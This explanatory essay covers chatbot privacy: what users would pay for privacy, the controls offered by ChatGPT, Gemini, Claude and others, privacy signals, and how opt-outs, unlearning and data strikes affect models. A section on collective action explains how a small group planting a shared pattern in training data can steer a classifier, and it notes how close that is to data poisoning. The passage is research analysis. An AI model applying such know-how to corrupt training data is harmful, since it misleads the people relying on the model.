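People may place a low value on keeping their data out of training partly because they are confused about what training involves. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support about how various controls would affect their willingness to use one. Controls for deleting conversations or accounts increased willingness most. Training opt-outs and processing on the user's own device did less, and participants had trouble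 understanding how they worked. Many doubted that any of the controls would do what the company promised. People who can picture a stranger reading their messages but not a model learning from them might well pay more to prevent the first, even if they would care about both once they understood them.

The dollar amounts from Zou's survey are uncertain. The choices were hypothetical, and Zou describes the results as relative valuations, not market prices. The estimates also exclude cases where someone rejected both plans, so they describe people who would take some plan and may miss those who object to every plan. Zou works for the company Profound, and no outside group has repeated the survey.

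Zou calls these figures willingness to pay, but the respondents owned neither plan and so had nothing to lose or protect. In the mall study, the choices of shoppers who did not start with a card fell between those of the two groups who did. By analogy, $11.20 is probably more than users of a free assistant would pay for a new protection and less than they would demand to give it up.

Users' past behavior suggests weaker demand. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Every plan in the choice experiment stated its training policy, but a customer who has never thought about the question is unlikely to look for a company with a better policy.

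Zou argues that lack of knowledge, more than lack of concern, keeps people from using privacy tools. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, out of a possible five such as temporary chats and history deletion, after allowing for concern and other differences. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. But the four-point gap between the least and most concerned users corresponds to about 0.67 more tools, twice the difference associated with knowledge, so which factor appears larger depends on how much of the concern scale is compared. The causal direction is also unclear, because people may learn the training policy when they go looking for a privacy setting.

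### Vague risks and verified labels

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when the risk to their data is uncertain, using small real payments. In an online shopping game, 610 participants earned coins, with 50 coins worth $1. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins, and one personalised by an AI system earned 35. The AI used the participant's data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. A comparison group faced the same odds of an equal surcharge set by lottery, with no leak. If people dislike leaks for reasons beyond money, fewer should use the AI when they risk a leak than when they risk only the lottery surcharge.

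When participants knew that the risk was exactly 30%, about half of them used the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, 56% of those facing the lottery used it, compared with 42% of those whose answers about risk, patience and generosity could leak and 34% of those whose gender, age and income range could leak. The difference between the two leak groups was small enough to be due to chance.

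Erlei and colleagues suggest that vagueness may have mattered because participants assumed the worst when the odds were unclear. At a 30% risk, the AI is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard basket, so only someone who would pay more than 6 coins to avoid the risk of a leak should refuse it. At 50%, it is worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins, the same as the standard basket, so a participant who assumes the worst would refuse it even if they disliked leaks only slightly.

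This is consistent with Cofone's view that uncertainty explains why people share, because the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Participants in the game knew exactly what they would lose in a leak and were unsure only how likely it was. People using a real chatbot may not know what could happen to their data at all, and harms they have never imagined can't deter them from sharing it.

In the last stage, participants bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round of the game. They could bid from 0 to 30 coins, and the experimenters drew the price at random, so participants again did best by bidding what the label was worth to them. The label could be worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, about 35 cents, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6, about 27 cents. Erlei and colleagues see this as evidence of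 strong demand for verified privacy.

The bids are weaker evidence of concern for privacy than they look. Participants who faced only the lottery bid about as much as the others, so the bids mostly reflected a wish to avoid losing money. For many participants, the best bid was also the exact middle of the permitted range, which people may choose when they are unsure what to bid. The changes in bids after participants learned their outcomes are better evidence. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while those who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

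In the second round of Erlei and colleagues' experiment, 80% of participants with the label used the personalised AI, compared with 43% of those without it. This suggests that such a label could help buyers who can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one. The result is best read as an upper limit on what a real label could achieve, because the label was perfectly accurate, participants had every reason to trust it, and the harm would have followed within minutes. Real labels fall short of this, and Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and apps' policies.

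### What a price cannot show

A buyer who counts only their own losses would pay at most s × H × d for a protection, the right-hand side of the earlier inequality, where s is their share of the harm, H is the total harm, and d is how much the protection lowers its probability. A regulator who sees only the bid, which is the product of the three, cannot tell a minor private risk from a large shared one. For example, a $3 bid could come from someone facing a personal loss of $3,000 that the protection makes 0.1 percentage points less likely, or from one of a thousand people who would share a loss of $3 million, with the same reduction in risk.

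How much people will pay for privacy also depends on their expectations, which may be wrong. People who doubt that a privacy control works, as many participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues did, will pay little for it even if they fear the harm it is meant to prevent.

The amount people would pay for privacy mostly leaves out harm to others. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to help a depressed friend and describes the friend's illness in detail. The amount he would pay to keep human reviewers from reading the conversation reflects his own embarrassment and any concern he has for his friend, but not what the friend would pay. Resale adds to the problem. According to *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, research on the value of privacy has concentrated on who gets access to data and has not fully captured the effects on others when companies resell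 it.

Finally, people will pay less to protect information that others already have. Acquisti and colleagues designed their experiment around purchases the women had not yet made, so that earlier disclosures could not affect the result. Real customers have been disclosing information for years. The researchers also describe a possible vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept money for their data more readily and end up feeling they have even less. A low price measured today may partly result from earlier data collection, so using it to show that the collection did no harm would be circular.

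## What the privacy settings of AI products control

After someone sends a message to a chatbot, the company stores the text and checks it for abuse. Depending on the product, the company may also train models on the conversation, save facts from it for later chats, use it to choose advertisements, share parts of it with other companies, or let staff read it. Most privacy settings control one or two of these uses and do not affect the others.

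The woman who asked ChatGPT about a medical symptom would have different choices with each provider. At three of the main ones in late 2026 she could stop the following, according to OpenAI, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Use of the conversation | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Can shorten it to 30 days or less | Can shorten it to 72 hours | Can delete chats, which takes up to 30 days |
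| Safety checks | Cannot stop them | Cannot stop them | Cannot stop them |
| Staff reading chats to improve the product | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it |
| Staff reading chats for safety reasons | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Training on new chats | Can stop it, with exceptions | Can stop it, with exceptions | Can stop it, with exceptions |
| Ads based on the chat | Can avoid them by paying or accepting lower limits | Google does not use chats for ads | Claude has no ads |

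### From storage to training

If a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the user's account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks a different period. If the user turns off the Keep activity setting, Google holds new chats for only 72 hours. Anthropic may keep Claude chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training on them. If its automated systems flag a chat for breaking its rules, Anthropic may keep that chat for up to two years, whatever the user has chosen.

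Staff at all three companies can read some conversations. OpenAI lists four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping users and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Google likewise stops using reviewers to improve its services when a user turns off Keep activity, but reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public. If a reviewer has already read a chat, deleting it doesn't remove the reviewer's copy, which Google disconnects from the account and keeps for up to three years.

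By default, Anthropic bars its employees from reading conversations, except when users share them as feedback or when the company needs to enforce its usage policy. Users who allow training let a few more people read their chats. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before anyone on the training staff sees the text. People in Zou's survey would pay more to prevent human review than any other use, but these settings only partly prevent it.

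The main training switch does not cover every use of a person's data. ChatGPT's voice mode and the working environments in OpenAI's coding tool Codex have separate controls for sharing data for training. OpenAI may also train on a personal account's conversations from sessions under a programme for sensitive security work, even with the main switch off. Google's settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may also use conversations that people attach to feedback. On Gemini, a complaint about one answer can include the last 24 hours of chats.

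When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic leaves both old and new chats out of future training, but chats it has already used remain in models it has trained and in training runs already under way.

### Memory, advertising and other companies

Memory, which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in new answers, has its own controls. Someone who keeps her chats out of ChatGPT's training may still find that it remembers a symptom she mentioned. Gemini's memory may draw on sensitive information from past chats, and a user who wants Google to stop using a particular chat this way has to delete it. Turning off memory in Microsoft's Copilot stops it from saving new facts but leaves the old ones in place until the user deletes them. Microsoft also uses Copilot chats to tailor what people see on its search engine Bing and its news site MSN, unless they switch off a setting called "One shared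 experience".

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and shows them to some people on its Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If a user turns off personalised ads, OpenAI stops using past chats, memories and ad history to choose them, but the current chat still affects which ads appear. OpenAI does not show ads in conversations about health, so the woman should not see one when she asks about her symptom, but she could see one when she asks about running shoes. A user can avoid ads altogether by buying a Plus or Pro plan, or by staying on the free plan with fewer messages and no image generation. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, not the conversations.

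Copilot bases non-personalised ads on the latest part of the current conversation. In an earlier version of the Copilot app, opting out of training did not stop Microsoft from using conversations for advertising. Google does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and promises to announce any change. Claude remains free of ads, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Meta gives users the least control over this step. Since 16 December 2025 it has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads people see on its apps. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and may then see ads for hiking boots. The company excludes topics such as health, religion and political views from ad targeting, and people can adjust their ad preferences. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep chats from influencing ads is not to use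 Meta AI. Avoiding the assistant is easier than leaving Facebook, since people can still read the feed, although PolitiFact found no way to deactivate the assistant there. Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* describes a plan to personalise the chatbot as well, using what people do outside Meta's apps. Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data.

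Information from the woman's conversation may also leave Google. If she asks Gemini to book an appointment at a clinic, it may pass on her name, address and other details she considers sensitive. The clinic's booking service then handles them under its own policy, and deleting the chat from Gemini does not delete the service's copy. Google also warns that Gemini can make mistakes, including sharing data with third parties unexpectedly. Some protective settings also remove useful features. For example, turning off Keep activity disconnects Gemini from a user's Gmail and other Google Workspace apps.

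### An audit of 30 products

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) counts these controls in 30 products from 18 companies. The initial sample of 22 companies included the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a *Forbes* list, and the makers of two other popular chatbots, xAI and DeepSeek. Four of the 22 had no AI assistant or agent platform for the public.

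In October 2026 one of the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, collect the companies' privacy policies, help pages and developer documents. A second AI agent checked each page, and the researchers then reviewed the pages. They listed every documented control that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit a use of data or an AI behaviour, 788 in all. The model then sorted the controls by type, and a second run gave largely the same results.

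| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of personalised ads | 10 of 23 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The totals vary because some controls do not apply to every product. Kochar and colleagues consider the low figures for advertising, analytics and human review particularly worrying because companies are adding more tracking technology to chatbots.

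A company that does not sell data has less need to offer an opt-out from sales, so a missing opt-out does not prove that a company sells data. Anthropic, for example, states that it does not sell data. The count also gives a developer platform with few users the same weight as ChatGPT, so the 6 of 30 products that let users refuse human review do not necessarily represent one in five chatbot users.

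Protection depends on which uses of data the controls stop, not on how many controls there are. Kochar and colleagues found 31 controls for Meta AI and 9 for DeepSeek, but if Fortune is right, none of Meta's lets a user chat with the assistant and keep every chat out of ad targeting. The audit covers only what companies document, not whether the controls work. The researchers worked from the United States and may have missed settings that appear only after logging in, under a business contract or in other countries.

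They judge the controls by a stricter standard than most law sets, which is that companies should collect and keep only what a task needs unless the user gives informed consent. Even private modes fall short of that standard. Claude stores incognito chats for 30 days and the search assistant Perplexity stores them for 24 hours, though the task may have taken a minute.

### What happens when people do nothing

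Only 40% of the controls in the audit had a description of their default setting, compared with 19% of the opt-outs that require a request to the company. Someone who reads the help pages may therefore still not know whether they need to act.

Studies of online tracking show how much default settings and the design of a request can affect people's choices. Since April 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, apps could track people by default, and users had to find a setting to turn tracking off. About a year after the change, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users worldwide who made a choice had agreed to tracking. Another firm, AppsFlyer, which counted differently, put the figure at nearly half. By either estimate, many people whom apps had tracked under the old default refused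 once a prompt made refusing as easy as agreeing.

Experiments with cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking, suggest that a banner's design affects how many people consent. In a 2019 study, Christine Utz and colleagues varied the banners that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by other companies if the banner strictly followed European privacy law, with tracking off by default and a separate choice for each purpose. Midas Nouwens and colleagues reported in 2020 that removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though only 40 people took part.

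Many people ignore a banner that doesn't block the page, so the 0.1% figure does not show that 99.9% of visitors object to tracking. Because the default determines whether ignoring the banner counts as a yes or a no, companies that start from opt-out can't treat the number of people who stay in as evidence of agreement. The mall shoppers' choices about gift cards also showed this.

Google, like OpenAI, trains on personal users' text by default, but it uses voice and video recordings to improve its services only if people turn that setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which had previously trained on chats only when users enabled it, moved to an opt-out model. Anthropic (2025) said that existing users who had not chosen a training setting by 8 October 2025 would have to do so before they could continue using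 Claude. Requiring a choice prevents inertia from deciding the matter, but the layout of the question can still push people towards one answer, as the missing "reject all" button did.

### Signals that carry one choice to many companies

Few people will take the time to opt out company by company. Engineers have tried to solve this with preference signals, which let a browser user or website owner state a choice once in a form that computers can read.

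Do Not Track was an early privacy setting in web browsers. When a user switched it on, the browser added a short message to every request for a web page, but nothing obliged the website to act on the message. Kochar and colleagues attribute the failure of Do Not Track to this reliance on self-regulation, and an earlier system for describing websites' data practices, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, failed for the same reason.

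Global Privacy Control sends a similar message but has legal force. Under California's privacy law, a business that receives the signal must treat it as a request not to sell or share the person's data, and every browser must offer it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over it. Compliance is improving slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, notes that Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the researchers behind the audit, also helped write the signal's specification, so the praise for it does not come from a neutral source. The comparison with Do Not Track is still useful because the two signals work in nearly the same way and differ mainly in whether anyone can be punished for ignoring them.

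Global Privacy Control can help chatbot users because some chatbots contain the same trackers as other websites. Kochar and colleagues cite research which found that these trackers can pass users' prompts, chat titles and chat links to outside companies. A title alone could reveal the woman's symptom. But the signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it does not stop the chatbot company from storing her conversation, letting staff read it or training on it.

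The newest signal would let websites refuse AI training. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for it on 30 October 2026. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that a site owner would add a few lines to robots.txt, a file that many sites already use to restrict crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. At present, owners who want to refuse training have to list each company's crawler and keep the list up to date. All four companies have promised to support the new method by 2027.

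The proposal has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many internet standards. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it as an individual draft, which anyone may do. Like Do Not Track, it is voluntary, but it seems more likely to succeed. It needs the cooperation of a few AI developers that have made public commitments, whereas Do Not Track needed that of a great many websites and advertising firms. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to respecting such preferences. Cooper's main criticism is that the signal covers too little, since it does not let a site keep its pages out of search or out of answers that a trained model composes from pages it has just looked up.

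The signal also gives readers and chatbot users no new choice. A woman who described her symptom on a patients' forum could not send it herself, because only the forum's owner can edit the file. It does not cover her ChatGPT conversations either, because OpenAI receives them directly rather than through a crawler.

AI agents make privacy signals harder to deliver. A browser can attach a privacy preference to every request because all of a person's web traffic passes through it. But when someone asks an agent to book a trip, the agent may hand the job to a travel company's agent, which passes the person's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The traveller usually knows about only the first agent. Kochar and colleagues found no field for a privacy preference in the two main protocols for such exchanges: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which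 connects agents to each other.

The researchers built eight demonstration systems to test whether they could send a preference anyway through a general-purpose field that both protocols already have. In one, a patient asked an assistant about a blood pressure reading. Without a preference, the conversation also went to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. With the preference set, it went to none of them, and the patient received the same answer. Another system researched a phone across eight technology publishers. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the requests, but the AI provider's own log barely changed.

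These demonstrations show that the technical obstacle is small, but not that companies would cooperate, because the researchers controlled every system involved. Users can check whether an agent kept anything if it runs on their own computer, but they have to trust the company if it runs on the company's servers overnight.

### Which harms the settings reduce

Privacy settings are most effective at limiting the exposure of a person's own conversations. Someone who uses Gemini every day has about 548 days of chats in storage under Google's 18-month default. If she turns off Keep activity and deletes her old chats, about three days remain, so a leak of everything Google stores with her account would expose less than one hundredth as many conversations. Deleting her chats does not remove copies that reviewers have already read, but Google stores those without a link to her account. This is one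 of the few cases where a single person's choice works almost by itself, without anyone else changing their settings.

Opting out of training makes a later model less likely to repeat what a user typed, and turning off personalised ads keeps past conversations from affecting which ads the user sees. Ads in ChatGPT and Copilot will still be based on the current conversation. No setting at the three companies in the table removes the risk that an employee will read a particular message, and all of them leave room for safety reviews, so the only sure way to avoid that risk is not to send the message.

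Privacy settings do not address harm from an AI product's answers. Kochar and colleagues exclude such harm from their classification, and give the example of a product that respects every privacy choice but still influences its user with leading replies.

Settings can also protect people who never chose them. The man who asked a chatbot about his friend's depression can delete the chat, which removes the friend's details along with his own. But the friend depends on him to do so and may never learn that the conversation took place.

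## What happens to a model when people withhold their data

A ChatGPT user who opts out of training will make the next model noticeably worse only if many others do the same or if the missing data contained something nobody else provides.

### How much a model loses when people leave

Models usually get better with more training data, but each addition helps less than the one before. Many researchers have found these diminishing returns with different algorithms and kinds of data, according to *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021). Suppose, for example, that a model's error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of people whose data it trains on. If a fraction f of them withhold their data, the error is multiplied by (1 − f)^(−0.1).

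| Share of people who leave | Increase in the model's error |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 26% |

These increases are relative, so a model that got 10% of answers wrong would get about 10.4% wrong after 30% of people left. The error would double only if 99.9% of people left. The exponent of 0.1 is only an illustration, and some systems lose accuracy much faster as data disappear.

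The curve also treats everyone's data as interchangeable. A model gets only slightly worse if a random 1% of a company's users leave, but if that 1% are nearly all the speakers of one language, its average error may barely change while its answers in that language get much worse.

### What happened when websites opted out

A growing number of website owners have refused AI crawlers since mid-2023. To measure the effect, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two small language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained one on a large collection of educational web pages and the other on the same collection without pages from sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Leaving out those pages removed 8% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

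Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one that respected the opt-outs averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, the average was 42.6%. Even on questions about recent changes and political claims, where news articles should help most, the model did no worse.

Copies of the missing text explain part of this. In the full collection, 0.35% of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times* website. After the opt-outs, 0.27% still did, because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. A publisher can opt out only for its own site, which leaves these copies available to crawlers.

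The test provides little evidence about the effect of having less text overall, because each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. A company with more text than it can use could also replace what people withheld, but one that already trains on everything it can find could not. The models were also too small to learn much detail. On four-option questions about *Times* articles, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the one trained without opted-out data scored 27.5%. Larger models memorise more, so opt-outs may reduce their performance more.

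Medicine was the exception to the general result. Fan and colleagues started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling, then trained it a little further with or without nine medical sites that had opted out, including WebMD and the JAMA Network. Adding those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of public health and scientific claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding ten major news sites to the same model did not help with questions based on Reuters articles.

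The gain from the medical text was small and did not appear on the biomedical questions in a shorter training run. The medical sites supplied about ten times as much text as the ten news sites, so quantity may explain some of the gain. But removing more than a thousand news publishers had hardly any effect, which suggests that the medical text mattered because it was harder to replace. People who hold scarce data, such as patients with a rare disease or the few experts in a field, should therefore have more influence over a model than the average user if they act together.

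### Deleting data after training

Withholding a person's data before training keeps it out of the model. Removing it afterwards is much harder, because training spreads the influence of each example across the parameters.

Machine unlearning is the removal of an example's influence from a trained model. Under the strictest definition, the resulting model must be statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard, but for a large model it means repeating the most expensive step. Faster methods adjust the existing model and only approximate the same result. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes current methods as not yet suitable for large-scale use.

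The European Union's GDPR and California's privacy law give people a right to have their personal data deleted. Vincent and colleagues point out that the effect on a model depends on whether regulators can also make the company retrain or delete it. There is some precedent in the United States, where in 2021 the FTC forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

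Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. Cianfarani and Cohen give a hypothetical example in which a company lets the public test a model and request deletions before releasing it. Bob finds that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he requests nothing. The company then unlearns other people's data, and the released model does repeat his information. They also cite an experiment in which removing the examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack made other examples more vulnerable.

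Cianfarani and Cohen analysed how much coordination matters for a simple model that memorises answers for two equally common types of record. The model guesses only if no records of a type remain, so deleting only some of them has no effect. The people requesting deletions can remove about half of all records, which is enough to eliminate one type only if that type happens to make up no more than its expected half. If they share information, they can see which type has fewer records and delete that one, succeeding about 75% of the time. Without sharing information, they have to guess which type to delete and succeed about 50% of the time.

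The researchers also trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and deleted 9,000 of them, or 36%, retraining as they went. Accuracy fell from about 88% by more than 4 percentage points, so the error rate rose by at least a third. On the illustrative curve, losing 36% of the data raises the error rate by only 4.6%. The data set was tiny by the standards of commercial AI, and small data sets have fewer redundant examples.

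Accuracy also depended on which pictures the researchers deleted. The classifier was 83.2% accurate after random deletions and 81.6% accurate when they deleted the most valuable pictures first. When they recalculated the value of the remaining pictures after each round, accuracy fell to 62.7%. No group of users could do this today, because it requires access to the whole training set and repeated measurements of what each picture contributes. The result is therefore better read as a worst case for the company than as a forecast.

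Companies can also limit the damage. With one approximate unlearning method, deleting the same number of pictures hardly reduced accuracy. The method may have preserved what the model learned from the remaining pictures, or it may have removed less of what the model learned from the deleted ones, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. A company could also replace the deleted pictures with new ones, a possibility the analysis leaves out.

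### Data strikes

In a data strike, people coordinate to withhold or delete their data in order to weaken a system or put pressure on its owner. Strikers may keep using the service, for example by browsing privately or not rating anything, so they give up less than they would in a boycott.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommender using two public data sets from the website MovieLens. The smaller had 1 million ratings from 6,040 users and the larger had 20 million ratings. They took the films that each user later rated four or five stars and measured what share of them appeared at the top of that user's recommendations. In the smaller data set, the share was 77.4% for the full system. It was only 1.4 percentage points lower for a system that gave everyone the same list, ranked by average rating.

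A strike by a random 30% of users lowered the figure to 76.7%, compared with 53.9% for a boycott of the same size, in which people leave the service entirely. The strike still removed half of what personalisation had added. A strike by 37.5% of users would have cut performance to that of a method introduced in 1999. Whether a company would care depends on what the lost accuracy is worth. Vincent and colleagues cite figures crediting personalisation with $1 billion in revenue at Netflix, though losing half the gain in accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean losing half the revenue.

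The strike was weaker against the larger data set, where 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation. Most of that loss fell on the strikers themselves, who had deleted the ratings that the system needed to make suggestions for them. Users who did not strike lost 4.2% of the benefit they got from personalisation, compared with 25.4% in the smaller data set. It took a strike by 77% of users in the larger data set to hurt them as badly as a 30% strike had in the smaller one.

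A data strike may do less damage to a chatbot than to a film recommender. A recommender can't tailor suggestions to someone whose ratings it lacks, but a chatbot can answer a question well without having trained on that person's conversations. Strikers would hardly notice a difference in their own answers, so the main effect would be a small loss in quality for everyone. In the larger MovieLens data set, that general loss was a smaller part of the strike's effect than the strikers' loss of personalized recommendations.

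Strikes by people with similar tastes had more concentrated effects. When half the women in the smaller data set went on strike, recommendations worsened by 0.38% for the other women and 0.09% for men. When users under 18 went on strike, the effect on the rest of their group was nine times the effect on everyone else. Among all the groups, the most active raters did 1.84 times as much damage to non-strikers as a random group with the same number of ratings. These results support the point about scarce data, but they also create a problem for organisers, because strikes do the most harm to people who resemble the strikers. A women's strike over discrimination would give other women a worse service, so some might refuse to join.

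Strikers could also give their data to a rival of the company they want to influence, as Vincent and Hecht propose in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* Because of diminishing returns, the data can improve a smaller rival's model more than losing them harms the original company's. If 10 million people leave a company that has data from a billion, its model's error rises by 0.1% on the illustrative curve. If they take their data to a rival that has data from 10 million others, the rival's data double and its model's error falls by 6.7%. This helps only if the rival behaves better than the company they left.

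### Planting a shared pattern

A group can also change the data it contributes instead of withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt et al., 2023) studies groups whose members all make the same small change to their data so that a model learns to associate it with an outcome they want. For instance, freelancers might add the same unusual formatting to their CVs so that a job platform's classifier links it to a skill in demand.

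The platform trains on a mixture of the group's altered data and everyone else's. If α is the group's share of the data and the platform picks the best possible classifier for that mixture, the group's rate of success is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the pattern. Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly ordinary data with the pattern point to some other label. Success means the classifier gives the desired label to someone who uses the pattern.

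Suppose the pattern appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary CVs and Δ has its worst value of 1. A group with 1% of the data is then sure of at least 99% success, and a group with 0.1% of at least 90%. At 0.01%, the formula guarantees almost nothing, because the group is no larger than the set of outsiders whose CVs contain the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest share that reaches a chosen level of success the critical mass. On a platform with a million CVs, the critical mass for 90% success is about 1,000 people. A strike by 1,000 people would barely affect the model, because its effect depends on the group's share of all the data, while a planted pattern only has to outweigh the few ordinary examples that look like it.

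Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model that sorted the CVs by skill. When members of a group could change both the text and the skill label attached to it, they controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. Real workers often can't choose their labels. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the CVs that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole data set. They could then get the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but not reliably to the top. The better trained the model was, the smaller the group needed to steer it.

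A group might also want the model to ignore a feature, such as a demographic detail that members don't want to affect their ranking. Hardt and colleagues analyse a strategy for this, which requires the group to know how the feature relates to outcomes across the population. No member could work that out alone, but a large group can estimate it from its pooled data.

Hardt and colleagues regard such groups as people legitimately pursuing their own interests, not as attackers. But the approach is technically close to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data to make a model misbehave. People promoting a fraudulent product could use it too, so companies have a good reason to screen their data for planted patterns. That screening may also remove patterns planted by workers.

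### Several groups at once

Real movements rarely consist of a single group. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines two groups with different goals acting on the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups.

Suppose four groups each control 10% of the data. If they all attach the same label to the same pattern, they have the power of a single group with 40%. If they use unrelated patterns, each has only the power of its own 10%. If they attach different labels to the same pattern, they compete, and the theory no longer guarantees that any of them will succeed.

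In a simulation, four groups together held 40% of the data on a platform that sorts neighbourhood records into four types of climate measure, such as planting for shade or reflective surfaces. The groups' average guaranteed success rate was 97% when they were about equal in size and wanted the same label, but close to zero when they wanted different labels. Groups with different aims can avoid this by choosing different patterns, though each then works alone.

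To check the guarantees, Battiloro and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on artificial data and on US census data. Success matched or exceeded the guaranteed minimum in 118 of 120 cases. But in more than a quarter of the set-ups the minimum was zero, so the theory guaranteed the groups no success. The theory also assumes that a group's members resemble the wider population before they change their data. Battiloro and colleagues can relax this assumption, but the guarantee then weakens as the group becomes less typical.

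### Obstacles to acting together

Recruiting enough strikers is hard when a service is popular. A 30% strike at Netflix would have required about 55 million subscribers when Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported the idea. Vincent, Hecht and Sen considered 30% realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that between 28% and 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. But those people had taken part in some campaign at some time, while a strike would require them all to join the same campaign at once.

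People who leave a service don't necessarily withdraw their data either. *Data Leverage* cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data.

Free riding is another obstacle. Hardt and colleagues use a simple model based on Olson's work. A member receives the full benefit S of the group's success and pays a cost c to take part, while an outsider receives a fraction γ of the benefit for free. Joining makes sense if S − c > γS, or S > c / (1 − γ). Suppose complete success is worth $100 to a member, outsiders get 80% of the benefit, and taking part costs $5. Joining is worthwhile once the group is achieving more than a quarter of its goal. Beyond that point, self-interest is enough to sustain the group, but some people have to join at a loss to get it there.

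If the group wants a better privacy policy for all users, outsiders get the full benefit too, so γ is 1 and no level of success gives anyone a selfish reason to join. The freelancers have an advantage because only CVs with the pattern benefit, although outsiders who discover the pattern could copy it.

Companies can also replace the data a group withholds. They can find republished copies, as happened with the news articles, buy similar data, recruit new users or use synthetic data generated by other models. The better these substitutes are, the less a strike hurts the company and the less influence strikers have. Companies also have the data to simulate a strike before it happens. Vincent, Hecht and Sen worry that companies could use such simulations to identify groups whose data they don't need and then ignore those groups' interests, which would leave minorities with less bargaining power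 than majorities.

Finally, differential privacy protects individuals but can weaken groups' influence on a model. It mathematically guarantees that a computation's output barely depends on whether any one person's data were included. To achieve this in training, a company limits how much each example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. The limit keeps a group's members from strongly shifting the model in one direction, and the noise obscures the influence they still have.

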